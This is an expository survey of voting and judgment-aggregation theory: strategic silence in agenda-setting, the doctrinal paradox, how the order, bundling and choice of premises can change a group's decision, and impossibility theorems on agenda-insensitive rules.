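The cooperative's agenda stays empty only if all three members hold back. Suppose Kim decides to sell the van, so that a parking ban would lower Kim's payoff by only 1.5. Having all three questions on the agenda would now give Kim 0.5, so Kim raises one, and Ida and Jon still end up with −3. The change in Kim's preferences has taken the agenda from empty to all three questions. Barberà Sàndez and Gerber find the same sensitivity in their own examples and connect it to Riker's view that political decisions are always open to upheaval.

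It also matters who may raise issues. If only Jon and Kim could do so, they would raise pets and stop there, because Ida could no longer respond. Each would get 1 and she would get −5. Requiring a seconder would have a similar effect in the cooperative, because it would remove the threat that protects a minority. Any two members could raise the question that hurts the third, who would then find no seconder to raise another. The cooperative would ban one activity, and which one would depend on who got together first. Barberà Sàndez and Gerber think their analysis could be adapted to require the consent of several members, but they don't do this.

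Members may also add to the agenda simply because they expect others to. In the 2001 draft, Dutta and colleagues describe two members who may nominate two candidates to a society, where one vote is enough to get in. Each member likes a different candidate, but dislikes the other candidate more strongly. If one member nominates, the other will respond, and both would rather admit nobody, so it is an equilibrium for neither to nominate. But their consistency condition also allows an equilibrium in which both candidates stand, because each member may nominate in the belief that the other will do so anyway, with the same result. Barberà Sàndez and Gerber use a stricter condition that rules this out by requiring that somebody strictly prefer the result of an addition to one of the alternatives.

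Taking turns can have the opposite effect. In another of Barberà Sàndez and Gerber's examples, there are three issues and everyone agrees on how to answer each. Member 1 wants the group to settle only issues 1 and 2, member 2 only issues 1 and 3, and member 3 only issues 2 and 3. Each would rather settle nothing than settle a different pair. If they speak in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, nobody raises anything. If member 1 raised issue 1, for instance, member 2 would add issue 3. Without a fixed order, member 1 can hope to raise issues 1 and 2 before anyone else speaks, and the agenda always ends up with two issues.

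The example also shows that silence is hard to sustain under this method. The agenda can't stop if even one member prefers one of the expected continuations to stopping, even if all the other continuations would be worse for that member. When members do stay silent, as in the cooperative, their silence doesn't depend on caution.

### Which issues a group can leave open

Barberà Sàndez and Gerber then consider voting by quota, in which a yes needs a fixed number of votes, and the amendment procedure with strategic voters. They show that under either rule, for any set of issues, some preferences lead the group to leave exactly those issues open in every equilibrium. Barberà and Gerber (2017) call these "anything goes" results in an earlier draft, *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies*.

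The construction for quota voting extends the cooperative's situation. Everyone agrees about the issues that are meant to come up, so somebody raises them. On each of the remaining issues, a different group of members loses something important, and everyone would be worse off overall if all those issues came up. Raising one would lead to the rest, so nobody raises any.

With quota voting and betweenness, there are two exceptions, at least when each issue matters to a member independently of the others:

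- A group can't leave just one issue open. Somebody would win the vote on it, and there is nothing else for the others to raise in reply.
- A group with an odd number of members that uses simple majority voting can't leave just two issues open. Any two majorities have at least one member in common, and that member would win on both.

The cooperative therefore needed three questions to stay silent, whereas the society's two members needed only two candidates. Under the amendment procedure, the only exception is when there are exactly two issues. In that case, the group will leave either both issues open or neither if members' preferences satisfy betweenness and their view of each issue doesn't depend on what happens to the other.

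The results mean that someone who knows the voting rule, but not the members' preferences, can predict very little about which issues will come up. Some agendas may still be impossible in a particular committee. In the cooperative, for example, the only equilibrium is for no member to add an issue.

Barberà Sàndez and Gerber point to national constitutions as rough evidence that leaving issues open is common. Of 70 major topics in a comparative survey, New Zealand's constitution covers 21% and Zimbabwe's covers 81%. Brunei's lists 2 human rights and Ecuador's lists 99. These figures can't show that drafters left issues out strategically. As Barberà Sàndez and Gerber acknowledge, drafters may also omit an issue because agreement would be hard to reach or because they fear making a lasting mistake.

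Under quota voting, an issue on which everybody agrees will come up as long as members' views on it don't depend on the other issues. If the cooperative's roof leaked and everyone wanted to repair it, somebody would propose the repair, but still nobody would bring up pets, subletting or parking. Under other rules, even Pareto-efficient ones, an issue on which everybody agrees may stay off the agenda. In one example, all three voters want the same answer to issue 1, but raising it would change the group's answer to issue 2 and bring issue 3 onto the agenda. They therefore settle only issue 2, although all of them would prefer to settle issue 1 as well.

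Barberà Sàndez and Gerber also find that every issue comes up if at least one member with the right to raise issues would rather have any answer than none. The same happens if more than half of the voters can raise issues and share a favourite result that settles every issue, provided the voting rule always chooses an option that beats all the others when there is one.

A more general condition is that leaving an issue open is the worst or second-worst result for members, so they have almost nothing to lose by raising it. The 2017 draft calls such members pessimistic. If those who may raise issues also disagree whenever the voters as a whole do, every issue comes up under quota voting and under any Pareto-efficient rule.

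Suppose Ida, Jon and Kim expect the landlord to settle any open question against them. Each values leaving their own activity unregulated at −4.9 and leaving each of the other two activities unregulated at −0.9. If they all stay silent, each now gets −6.7, compared with −3 for three bans, so they put all three questions to a vote. Strategic silence is therefore most likely when members think an open question may stay open or may later be settled in their favor.

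### Silence under a Pareto-efficient rule

The cooperative's voting rule isn't Pareto-efficient. If the members rejected all three bans, each would get 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, but voting question by question gives each of them −3. Silence can also occur under an efficient rule. Barberà Sàndez and Gerber's strongest example uses the amendment procedure, which is Pareto-efficient when voters are strategic.

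Three members of a society may nominate two candidates, here called Lena and Max. If both stand, the members vote on the four possible combinations as packages. Their rankings include the following results:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | only Max gets in | no nominations | both rejected | both get in | only Lena gets in |
| Voter 2 | only Lena gets in | no nominations | both rejected | both get in | only Max gets in |
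| Voter 3 | both get in | only Max gets in | no nominations | only Lena gets in | both rejected |

If only Lena stands, voters 2 and 3 admit her, but voter 1 would rather have both candidates rejected. If only Max stands, voter 2 would likewise rather have both rejected. So if both would be rejected when they stand together, voter 1 responds to Lena's nomination by nominating Max, and voter 2 responds to Max's by nominating Lena. All three voters prefer no nominations to that result, so nobody nominates anyone.

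Whether the contest ends that way depends on the order of the votes:

| Order in which the packages come up | Result if both stand | Who stands |
|---|---|---|
| both rejected, only Max, only Lena, both get in | both rejected | nobody |
| both get in, only Lena, both rejected, only Max | both get in | Lena and Max |
| only Max, only Lena, both get in, both rejected | only Max gets in | Lena and Max |

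In the first row, "both get in" enters last. It would beat either candidate alone but lose to "both rejected". Strategic voters therefore treat the first vote as a choice between rejecting both candidates and admitting both, and voters 1 and 2 choose rejection. In the other rows, the contest ends with the favourite result of voter 3 or voter 1, who makes sure that it takes place.

A chair who wants neither candidate considered can announce the first order and leave the rest to the members, without blocking a nomination or even having a vote. Here the order determines whether the group votes at all, as well as which option wins. This works only if the members believe that the chair will keep to the announced order. If they thought the chair might switch to the third order once both candidates were standing, voter 1 would nominate Max.

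In the same example, changing one voter's preference can undo this. If voter 1 came to prefer rejecting both candidates to making no nominations, and all other preferences stayed the same, both candidates would stand even under the first order.

### Why the two models disagree

Dutta and colleagues prove that a Pareto-efficient rule leads to the same outcomes as a complete agenda, while Barberà Sàndez and Gerber find an efficient rule under which the group adds nothing to the agenda and gets an outcome that no complete agenda produces. Both findings are correct because adding to the agenda has different effects in the two models.

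When a member adds an option, the earlier options remain, including the status quo, so an efficient rule won't choose a new winner if every member prefers the status quo. But when a member raises an issue, the group can no longer leave that issue open. After the members nominate Lena and Max, they can choose among four packages, none of which is "no nominations". Rejecting both is efficient among those four, even though everyone would have preferred no nominations. The proof for complete agendas fails here because it relies on the earlier winner still being available.

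The disagreement therefore depends on whether the group can still decide to leave an issue open after somebody has raised it. If withdrawing both nominations were one of the packages the society could vote for, an efficient rule would never reject both candidates. Voter 1 or voter 2 would have less to fear from a nomination, and the chair's announcement would lose its effect. Dutta and colleagues' model is closer to a parliament in which a defeated bill leaves the law unchanged. Barberà Sàndez and Gerber's is closer to nominations if a public rejection is worse for a candidate's supporters than never having nominated the candidate.

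A right to postpone doesn't help if the rule for using it is inefficient. Suppose the cooperative's members voted on each question separately, choosing between a ban, permission and leaving it open. Two of the three would still vote for each ban, and everyone would still end up with −3. To avoid this, the members would need to vote on the three questions as a package, with the option of leaving all three open.

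Both models assume that members know one another's preferences, and neither covers committees that are unsure about an issue's merits. Ida's silence makes sense only if she knows that Jon and Kim would outvote her on pets. If she thought they liked the dog, she might raise the question herself.

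## How can the choice of propositions change a group's judgment?

In the housing cooperative, a ban on pets left the members free to decide either way on parking. Other groups vote on propositions that are logically connected, so the answers to some settle the answers to others. Whoever chooses the propositions can then influence the group's answer to one question by changing which propositions it votes on.

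The best-known example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who described it in 1986. A court must rule for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant breached it, and for the defendant otherwise. In the version in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, one judge thinks there was no contract, but that the defendant's conduct would have breached one. The three judges' views are as follows:

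| | Contract? | Breach? | Rule for the plaintiff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the plaintiff wins if the court votes on each of the two grounds and loses if it votes on the verdict. Kornhauser and Sager called this kind of conflict the doctrinal paradox. Legal scholars still disagree about which method a court should use.

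List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that the problem goes beyond majority voting. If a rule counts all members equally and applies the same formula to the votes on every proposition, then for propositions connected like these, it will fail to turn some sets of consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent group judgment. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, separates this "discursive dilemma", an inconsistency among the group's judgments, from the doctrinal paradox, a conflict between two procedures. A manipulator can exploit the conflict between procedures.

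### One question or three

Suppose a town will repair its roads only if the roads are important, the weather is right and the money is available. Twenty percent of voters doubt only the importance, another 20% only the weather, and another 20% only the money. The remaining 40% believe all three conditions are met.

| Questions on the ballot | Support | Repairs go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance; weather; money | 80%; 80%; 80% | yes |
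| Importance and weather together; money | 60%; 80% | yes |
| All three together | 40% | no |

A supporter of the repairs would ask about each of the three conditions separately. An opponent would ask whether all three hold, since merging only two of them leaves a majority in favour. Voters can answer either ballot honestly, because each condition has majority support but most voters think the repairs shouldn't go ahead.

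The supporter benefits because the opponents disagree about which condition fails. If all 60% doubted the money, that question would fail. With three conditions, the supporter may not need any allies. If a different third of the voters rejected each condition, each would pass with two-thirds support, although nobody thought that all three held. This can't happen with two conditions, because two minorities can't cover the whole electorate.

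Splitting the question is also safe for the supporter. Anyone who thinks all the conditions hold accepts each of them, so if the combined question would pass, the separate ones will too. This assumes everybody agrees on which conditions must hold. A resident who wanted the repairs because they create jobs might vote no on importance, and the supporter would lose a vote by asking about it.

The best choice of ballot is reversed when any one of several grounds is enough to justify the conclusion. Suppose a school must close if either its roof or its wiring is unsafe. One of three inspectors thinks only the roof is unsafe, another thinks only the wiring is, and the third thinks both are safe. Each claim fails two to one, yet two of the three inspectors think the school must close. Someone who wants the school to close therefore does better with a single vote on closure, and someone who wants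 it to stay open does better with separate votes on the roof and the wiring.

### Which proposition comes last

A chair who can't reword the propositions may still be able to choose their order. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002, final version 2004) studies groups that decide one proposition at a time. The group follows the majority on each proposition unless its earlier decisions imply an answer, in which case it adopts that answer. List calls this "priority to the past". A group may work this way because the law requires it to follow precedent, because breaking a commitment would damage its credibility, or because reversing a decision would cost too much.

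The central bank board from the first section shows the effect. The table uses a pattern of judgments from Grossi, in *A Crash Course in Judgment Aggregation*, where the propositions are p, "if p then q" and q:

| | The economy will grow (p) | If it grows, prices will rise (if p then q) | Prices will rise (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
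| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The three majority judgments can't all stand, so the board has to give one up. Under priority to the past, it gives up whichever comes last:

| The board votes on | Its votes commit it to |
|---|---|
| p and "if p then q" | accepting q: prices will rise |
| p and q | rejecting "if p then q": growth won't raise prices |
| "if p then q" and q | rejecting p: the economy won't grow |

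In a majority cycle with sincere voters, a chair puts their favourite option last, whereas here the chair puts last the proposition on which they disagree with the majority. A group that revised its earlier decisions to fit its latest vote would have the opposite weakness, because the last majority would always prevail.

List's main example adapts one from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A government of three ministers has to decide on spending and taxes. Everyone agrees that it can increase two of three kinds of spending without raising taxes, but not all three.

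| | More for education | More for health care | More for defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minister 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Minister 3 | no | yes | yes | no |

If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out an increase. It then approves more money for education and health care but has to refuse more for defence, although two ministers favour it. If taxes come last, the government approves all three spending increases and then has to raise taxes, which every minister opposes. Someone who wants more for defence and no tax increase can get both by putting taxes first and defence second, so that education or health care comes last and is refused.

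A minister can also overcome an unfavourable order by voting dishonestly. Suppose the ministers vote on taxes, education, health care and defence, in that order, and minister 3 cares most about defence. Minister 3 favours health care but votes against it, which defeats it. The government then has room for defence, which passes two to one.

List proves that the order in which a group takes questions can reverse its decision on a proposition exactly when the group's initial majority views imply both that proposition and its negation. Under any alternative to majority voting that counts members equally and always produces an answer, the order will still matter for some consistent individual views.

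List assumes that extra support never counts against a proposition, and that members never prefer a result that is further from their own views. Under these assumptions, List shows that whenever the order of the propositions makes no difference to the result, no single member can gain by voting dishonestly. The reverse doesn't hold, because the order may matter even when no single vote can change the result.

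Under majority voting with an odd number of members, the order of the propositions doesn't matter if the members can stand in a line such that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority then agrees on every proposition with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The central bank board can't form such a line because each member is alone in their answer to one of the propositions and would have to stand at an end, but only two can.

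A single person can be manipulated in the same way. In another of List's examples, somebody believes that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this rules out compulsory national service. The same person believes that national service reduces crime, and that this would justify it. They will reject national service if they consider freedom first and accept it if they consider crime first. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) use the model to explain framing effects, in which a person's choices change with how someone presents a problem. This person's views are inconsistent, whereas each minister's views are consistent and only the majority views clash.

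### Bundling attacks

A chair who can merge questions can influence the outcome even when the questions are unrelated. In *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation*, Alon, Falik and colleagues (2013) consider a chair who wants a panel of judges to approve every issue. The chair may sort the issues into any number of bundles, and each judge gives one answer per bundle. Judges treat all issues as equally important and approve a bundle if they support at least half of its issues. The majority decides each bundle.

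This rule suits packages of separate measures, such as tax reliefs for different businesses, where a voter can accept one bad measure to get two good ones. It doesn't suit the road ballot, because a voter who doubts any of the conditions has to deny that all of them hold. The bridge vote in the first section also failed because each of two councillors doubted one of the two claims. If the councillors had voted like these judges, the bundle would have passed unanimously.

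In an example that Alon and colleagues take from the legal scholar Saul Levmore, five judges consider three issues:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | All three as a bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | no | no | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Judge 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Judge 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

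Every issue fails on its own by three to two, but the bundle passes by three to two. The chair benefits because the yes answers are concentrated among three judges, while judges 1 and 2 would reject the bundle even if they opposed fewer of its issues. A bundle passes only if at least half of the judges each support at least half of its issues, so the chair can't get every issue through if fewer than a quarter of all the individual answers are yes.

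Alon and colleagues also ask how often such an attack is possible, assuming that each judge independently agrees with the chair on each issue with the same probability. If that probability is at least one half, it becomes almost certain, as the number of issues grows, that some set of bundles will get every issue approved. If it is below one half and there are enough judges, the chair almost certainly can't win even one issue by bundling.

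When the probability is above one half, the chair can put everything into one bundle. The case of exactly one half is harder, because about half of the issues would fail on their own. In the proof, the chair takes issues with slightly less than majority support and groups them in threes. Some of these small bundles pass by chance. The chair then puts all the other issues into one large bundle. Without some of the weaker issues, this bundle has slightly more support than opposition, so it passes.

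Bundling matters most when opinion is evenly divided, because if many judges each lean towards the chair's view, nearly every issue would pass separately anyway. Alon and colleagues prove that finding the right bundles is computationally hard in the worst case. But when there are many issues and opinions are random and evenly divided, a quick method almost always finds them.

People who agree on one political issue tend to agree on others, so real opinions aren't independent. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, tested bundling on opinions from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. They formed 1,000 imaginary committees of 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others, and gave each committee 11 policy issues. They then searched for the bundles that would most help an agenda setter who disagreed with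 the majority on every issue.

In all 1,000 committees, the setter could win more issues than the majority. The setter usually won seven or eight of the 11, and in one committee won 10, losing only on free trade agreements. However, these committees were more divided than the public because Jones and colleagues dropped the four issues with the most agreement, along with everyone who was neutral on any remaining issue, which left 844 of about 8,300 respondents. They also assumed that the setter knew every member's opinions and that members voted sincerely and cared equally about all the issues.

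One of their constructed examples shows how an agenda setter can defeat a popular bundle. Seven voters consider seven issues, each of which has a majority of four to three. Each voter supports four of the seven, so the issues would pass unanimously as a bundle. If the setter adds two issues that nobody supports, each voter supports only four of nine, and the bundle fails unanimously.

Splitting a bundle can be just as effective. Three vegetarians, three meat-lovers and one person who likes everything are ordering a pizza. They vote six to one against having all the toppings, because each group dislikes the other's toppings slightly more than it likes its own. A seller who asks about the meat and vegetable toppings separately wins both votes four to three. Such reversals are uncommon without a manipulator. When Jones and colleagues generated random opinions and split bundles in two at random,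 the votes on both halves reversed the original decision in only about 3% to 9% of cases.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

Theorists call the court's two methods premise-based and conclusion-based voting. In premise-based voting, the group votes on the grounds for a decision and derives the decision from the results. In conclusion-based voting, it votes only on the decision and makes no finding about the grounds. *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) compares how well the two methods resist dishonest voting.

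Supporters of deliberative democracy, who hold that groups should base their decisions on shared reasons, usually prefer premise-based voting. It is also more likely to reach the right conclusion if members are more likely to be right than wrong about each premise and certain independence assumptions hold. In a small group, however, this advantage depends on which premises are true. Suppose three members are each right 60% of the time on each of two premises, independently. If both premises are true, the group accepts the conclusion 42% of the time under premise-based voting and 30% under conclusion-based voting. If only one is true, the group wrongly accepts the conclusion 23% of the time under premise-based voting and 15% under conclusion-based voting.

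Dietrich and List give the example of a tenure committee with the same pattern of judgments as the court. A candidate deserves tenure only if they are good at both teaching and research. Member 1 thinks the candidate is good at both, member 2 thinks they are good only at teaching, and member 3 only at research. If the committee votes directly on tenure, nobody gains by lying. If it votes on the premises and everyone is honest, the candidate gets tenure. Member 3 could prevent this by voting no on research, against their own judgment.

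Whether member 3 would do so depends on what they want. Dietrich and List distinguish two kinds of member:

- **Outcome-oriented members** care only that the group's conclusion matches their own judgment about the conclusion.
- **Reason-oriented members** care only that the group's judgments on the premises match their own. They may care because the findings set precedents, for example.

Some people want a group to reach a judgment that they themselves think is false. For example, the owner of an oil company may believe that carbon emissions cause global warming but want a panel to deny it because a tax depends on the finding.

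Premise-based voting gives members no incentive to vote dishonestly if they are all reason-oriented. The group decides each premise by a separate majority vote, so a member's vote on teaching can't affect the finding on research. On each premise, an honest vote can only move the group towards that member's own judgment. If member 3 voted no on research, the committee would reject a premise that member 3 accepts, and member 3 would gain nothing they care about.

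Outcome-oriented members do best by voting on each premise as if it were the conclusion. Those who think the candidate deserves tenure vote yes on both premises, as they would anyway. The others vote no on both, even on a premise they accept. This strategy is weakly dominant, since an extra no vote can never make tenure more likely.

| | Teaching, honest vote | Research, honest vote | Teaching, strategic vote | Research, strategic vote |
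|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | no |

Each premise now gets as many votes as tenure itself would get, so the committee denies tenure, as it would under conclusion-based voting. Dietrich and List prove that if members play these dominant strategies, the two procedures always lead to the same conclusion when that conclusion requires all of its premises, or at least one of them. But the procedures leave different records, because the strategic committee has officially found that the candidate is bad at both teaching and research, although a majority thinks the candidate is good at each. If another committee later relied on those findings, it would be relying on votes that misstated members' views.

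As in the issue-list game, there are also equilibria in which some members use dominated strategies. In one, all three members vote yes on both premises, and the candidate gets tenure.

The difference between the procedures reflects a general result from Dietrich and List, who show that a rule gives nobody an opportunity to manipulate exactly when it meets two conditions. The group's judgment on each proposition must depend only on the votes on that proposition, and extra support must never count against it. Premise-based voting breaks the first condition, since the judgment on tenure depends on the votes on teaching and research. Conclusion-based voting meets both, but leaves the premises undecided. For propositions connected in this way, a rule that meets both conditions, always gives complete and consistent judgments, and allows either answer to every open question must be a dictatorship.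 These conditions concern false votes on a fixed set of propositions, not changes to the set itself.

### What this means for a member who proposes the premises

A member who wants the group to accept a conclusion can look for premises that each have majority support and together imply it. This works best with reason-oriented colleagues, who will vote honestly on each premise even if they can see what conclusion will follow. If the colleagues are outcome-oriented and the conclusion requires all the premises, the choice of premises makes no difference, because opponents of the conclusion will vote against every premise and the group will reach the same conclusion as in a direct vote.

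The condition that protects premise-based voting from dishonest members therefore also leaves it most open to manipulation by whoever writes the ballot. Dietrich and List treat members' motives as an empirical question, noting that supporters of deliberative democracy often expect people to be reason-oriented in deliberation, while economists more often assume that people care about outcomes. If the supporters of deliberative democracy are right, members of a deliberating group will be honest about the premises, and whoever proposes those premises will have considerable influence over the conclusion.

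A proposer with outcome-oriented colleagues could try to hide the connection between the premises and the conclusion, for example by holding votes on the premises before mentioning the conclusion. Members can't vote strategically on teaching and research if they don't know that the committee will use the results to decide on tenure.

The form of the premises also matters. One of the central bank chair's two premises is a conditional. In everyday speech, a member can reject both premises. In the standard logic these models use, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so anyone who rejects the conditional has to accept that the economy will grow. If the board requires consistent answers, each opponent of the chair's conclusion can reject only one premise, and enough of them have to reject the same one to block the conclusion.

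Members 2 and 3 both think that prices won't rise, but member 2 rejects the conditional and member 3 rejects growth, so both premises pass. If member 3 joins member 2 in rejecting the conditional, it fails. But if each switches to the other's position at the same time, both premises pass again. The chair can therefore win even against opponents who care only about the outcome, if they fail to coordinate. The theorem about outcome-oriented members doesn't cover this case, because prices could rise without growth.

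## Can a rule for combining judgments be immune to the choice of propositions?

The central bank's chair changed the board's conclusion about inflation without anyone voting dishonestly, so a rule that only discourages false votes would not have helped. The board would need a rule for combining judgments that reaches the same conclusion whichever propositions the chair chooses. Dietrich studies when such a rule exists and finds that the stronger forms of this immunity rule out almost everything except dictatorship, in which the group always adopts the same member's answers.

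Dietrich supposes that a group of at least three people has a rule, possibly a different one, for every agenda the chair may choose, and that the chair may always call a vote on one proposition alone. Members may hold any consistent set of views, and they keep those views whatever is on the agenda, so only the rules can cause a reversal in the group's judgment. The group must answer every question on the agenda, and its answers must be consistent.

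### Three kinds of immunity

Under basic agenda-insensitivity, the group's answer to a proposition on the agenda never depends on which other propositions are on it. Premise-based voting fails this test because the tenure committee's decision can change when the chair adds teaching and research to the agenda.

Majority voting on each proposition is immune to added propositions as long as the results are consistent, because adding one doesn't change the votes on the others. The central bank's chair got around this by taking inflation off the agenda, so that the answers to the other propositions implied the answer on inflation.

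Full agenda-insensitivity covers implied answers too. If two agendas both settle a proposition, they have to settle it the same way. Even this definition doesn't cover the chair's two propositions, because they don't always settle whether prices will rise. A board that denied growth but accepted "if the economy grows, prices will rise" would leave the question open. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, had already shown how a chair can ensure that the propositions always settle it, by using "if and only if". The member who expects neither growth nor inflation accepts that prices will rise if and only if the economy grows. The member who expects both also accepts it, so it passes two to one. Growth also passes two to one. The two results together imply inflation, which two of the three members deny.

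Focal agenda-insensitivity protects only the views that every member shares. The road ballot violates it if a different third of the voters doubts each condition. Every voter would then vote no on a single question combining the three conditions, but each condition would pass if voted on separately, so changing the agenda would reverse a unanimous judgment.

### What each kind requires

Dietrich's analysis relies mainly on two conditions. One is independence, the requirement from the previous section that the group decide each proposition using only the votes on that proposition.

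The other condition is that the rule must preserve implicit consensus. If every member's answers imply some claim that the agenda settles, the group's answers must imply it too, even if the claim isn't on the agenda. Many familiar rules break this condition. Suppose three voters rank four options a-y-b-c, b-y-c-a and c-y-a-b. Everyone agrees that y is second best, but the Borda count puts y first with 9 points and gives each of the others 7.

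The condition requires the group to adopt one member's complete set of answers. In a group of three, each member's answers imply the claim "everything member 1 believes is true, or everything member 2 believes is true, or everything member 3 believes is true", so the group's answers must imply it too. They can do so only if they match some member's answers in full. The rule need not be a dictatorship, because the member whose answers the group adopts can change as people's views change.

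Dietrich proves that basic agenda-insensitivity is equivalent to independence plus coherence. Coherence requires that when the chair extends an agenda, the group's answers to the old questions stay the same for at least some of the ways members could answer the new ones. Independence is necessary because any proposition on an agenda could also be voted on alone, and in that vote the group's answer can depend only on who accepts the proposition. Basic agenda-insensitivity requires the same answer on the longer agenda, so there too it can depend only on who accepts the proposition.

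The same reasoning shows that full agenda-insensitivity requires independence for every proposition the agenda settles, along with a stronger form of coherence.

Suppose every member's answers imply some claim. In a vote on that claim alone, everyone would say yes. A group that always adopts a set of answers shared by all its members would then accept the claim too, and focal agenda-insensitivity requires it to do the same on every other agenda that settles the claim. For such groups, focal agenda-insensitivity is therefore equivalent to preserving implicit consensus.

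### Why three questions are enough for a dictator

Dietrich's main theorem is that, for almost every agenda with more than two questions, only a dictatorship satisfies both independence and the preservation of implicit consensus. This holds even when the questions are unconnected, as when three members judge whether it is sunny, whether it is warm and whether it is windy.

Some members win on a question if the group gives their answer when everyone else gives the opposite one. Independence alone allows a pair of members to win on one question and lose on another. But if members 1 and 2 say it is both sunny and warm, and member 3 says it is neither, then each member gives the same answer to both questions, so the group has to as well. Therefore, if members 1 and 2 win on one question, they also win on the other. A similar argument, in which each member gives opposite answers to the two questions,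 shows that it doesn't matter whether the winners say yes or no.

Two different members can't each have the power to get a proposition accepted alone. If members 1 and 3 both had it, and only member 1 said that it is sunny and only member 3 said that it is warm, the group would conclude that it is sunny and warm, although nobody believes both.

However, somebody must be able to win alone. If nobody could, every pair would win, because the group has to side with either the pair or the person who disagrees. If each member then denied a different one of the three claims, each claim would have two supporters and the group would accept all three, although everyone thinks one is false. The road ballot follows this pattern.

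Exactly one member can therefore win alone. If it is member 1, then members 2 and 3 each lose alone, so any pair that includes member 1 also wins, and the group always follows member 1.

Dietrich's proof applies to groups of any size and to connected propositions. It requires three propositions, any one of which could be false while the other two are true. In the court case, "there was a contract", "the defendant breached it" and "the defendant is not liable" have this property.

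### Agendas that escape

The theorem does not apply to agendas with one or two questions. A majority supports each of the group's answers, and any two majorities of the same odd-sized group share at least one member. That member's answers match the group's, so majority voting preserves any implicit consensus.

The other exception is a nested agenda, in which each proposition implies the next. Suppose the central bank's board considers whether prices will rise by at most 2%, at most 3% and at most 4%, and its three members expect 1.5%, 2.5% and 5%. The majority answers are no, yes and yes, the same as those of the middle member, who expects 2.5%. The majority always matches the middle member on a nested agenda, whichever thresholds the chair picks.

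Even here, the agenda can affect the group's judgment. The group's answers imply that prices will rise by between 2% and 3%, but if the chair asked about that directly, only one member would say yes.

Classifying agendas by whether they force an impossibility is an established approach, which Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces to Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe. Dietrich combines such results with the characterizations above:

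| Immunity the group wants | Agendas on which it can't avoid a dictator |
|---|---|
| Basic, respecting unanimity | "strongly connected" agendas, such as rankings of three or more options |
| Full | all agendas with two or more questions, unless the group's answers never change |
| Focal | none |
| Basic and focal, respecting unanimity | all agendas with three or more questions, unless they are nested |

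An agenda is strongly connected if it meets two conditions. First, one can reason from any proposition on it to any other, in one or more steps, with the help of further propositions. Second, it contains a contradictory set of propositions, all of them needed for the contradiction, that becomes consistent when two of them are negated. The court's agenda of contract, breach and liability fails the first condition because no chain of reasoning leads from rejecting one of these propositions to accepting another.

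The court could therefore adopt a rule of accepting a claim only if every judge accepts it. This rule satisfies independence, always gives consistent answers and has no dictator. But if some judges thought there was only a contract and the others thought there was only a breach, the court would deny both claims, although every judge accepted one of them.

This escape also fails if the chair may choose a larger agenda that contains the court's three questions and forces a dictatorship, because coherence then makes the same person a dictator on the smaller agenda too.

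### Keeping independence only for premises

The 2006 paper matches different forms of independence to the manipulations they prevent:

| Independence holds for | The chair can't reverse an answer by |
|---|---|
| each proposition on the agenda | adding or removing other propositions |
| each complete combination of answers | describing the same decision in other terms |
| every proposition the agenda settles | changing the agenda in any way |

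This assumes that the group decides a given proposition by the same method whenever it comes up. The last row also requires that extra support never counts against a proposition and that a weaker claim is never harder to accept than a stronger one.

Preventing a group's decision from changing when it is merely described in other terms is enough to produce a dictator as soon as there are two questions. Two unconnected questions, such as whether it is sunny and whether it is warm, allow four combinations of answers, and the group has to choose one. Unless its answer is fixed in advance, it has to choose a combination that somebody holds. Suppose three members hold three different combinations and the group chooses member 1's. That choice depends only on who holds the combination, so members 2 and 3 can switch to any other combination without changing the result. Member 1 can therefore impose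 that combination alone. Dietrich shows that member 1 must also be able to impose every other combination.

Dietrich also thinks independence is a questionable ideal. A group that decides each proposition separately can't use the reasons it has accepted to decide whether to accept a conclusion. The proposed alternative is premise-based voting, which needs independence only for a chosen set of premises.

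Deciding the premises by majority vote and deducing the other answers from them works if the premises are logically independent of one another and settle every question on the agenda. With an odd number of members, it is then the only method that gives every member and every premise the same weight, never counts extra support against a premise, and always produces complete and consistent answers. Dietrich leaves open how a group should choose its premises.

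### Bonn or Berlin?

That open question matters because a decision can have several equally good sets of premises. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) adapts an example from 1991, when the German parliament debated whether to move from Bonn to Berlin. Suppose a committee of three must assign the parliament and the government each to one of the two cities. Member 1 wants both to move, member 2 only the parliament, and member 3 only the government.

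| Premises | Majority answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament should move; government should move | yes; yes | both move |
| Parliament should move; both should be in the same city | yes; no | only the parliament moves |
| Government should move; both should be in the same city | yes; no | only the government moves |

In each row the premises are logically independent and together settle every other proposition, so Dietrich's theorem applies to all three. Whoever picks the premises can get any member's preferred result. As Cariani and colleagues point out, nothing makes "the government should move" more basic than "both should be in the same city", and the German parliament considered motions on both subjects.

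A rule is translation invariant if its results don't depend on which propositions the group treats as basic. If there are at least two more possible combinations of answers than there are members, any such rule provably has to sort the members into blocs that agree on everything and adopt the view of one bloc. The choice of bloc may depend only on who belongs to each one.

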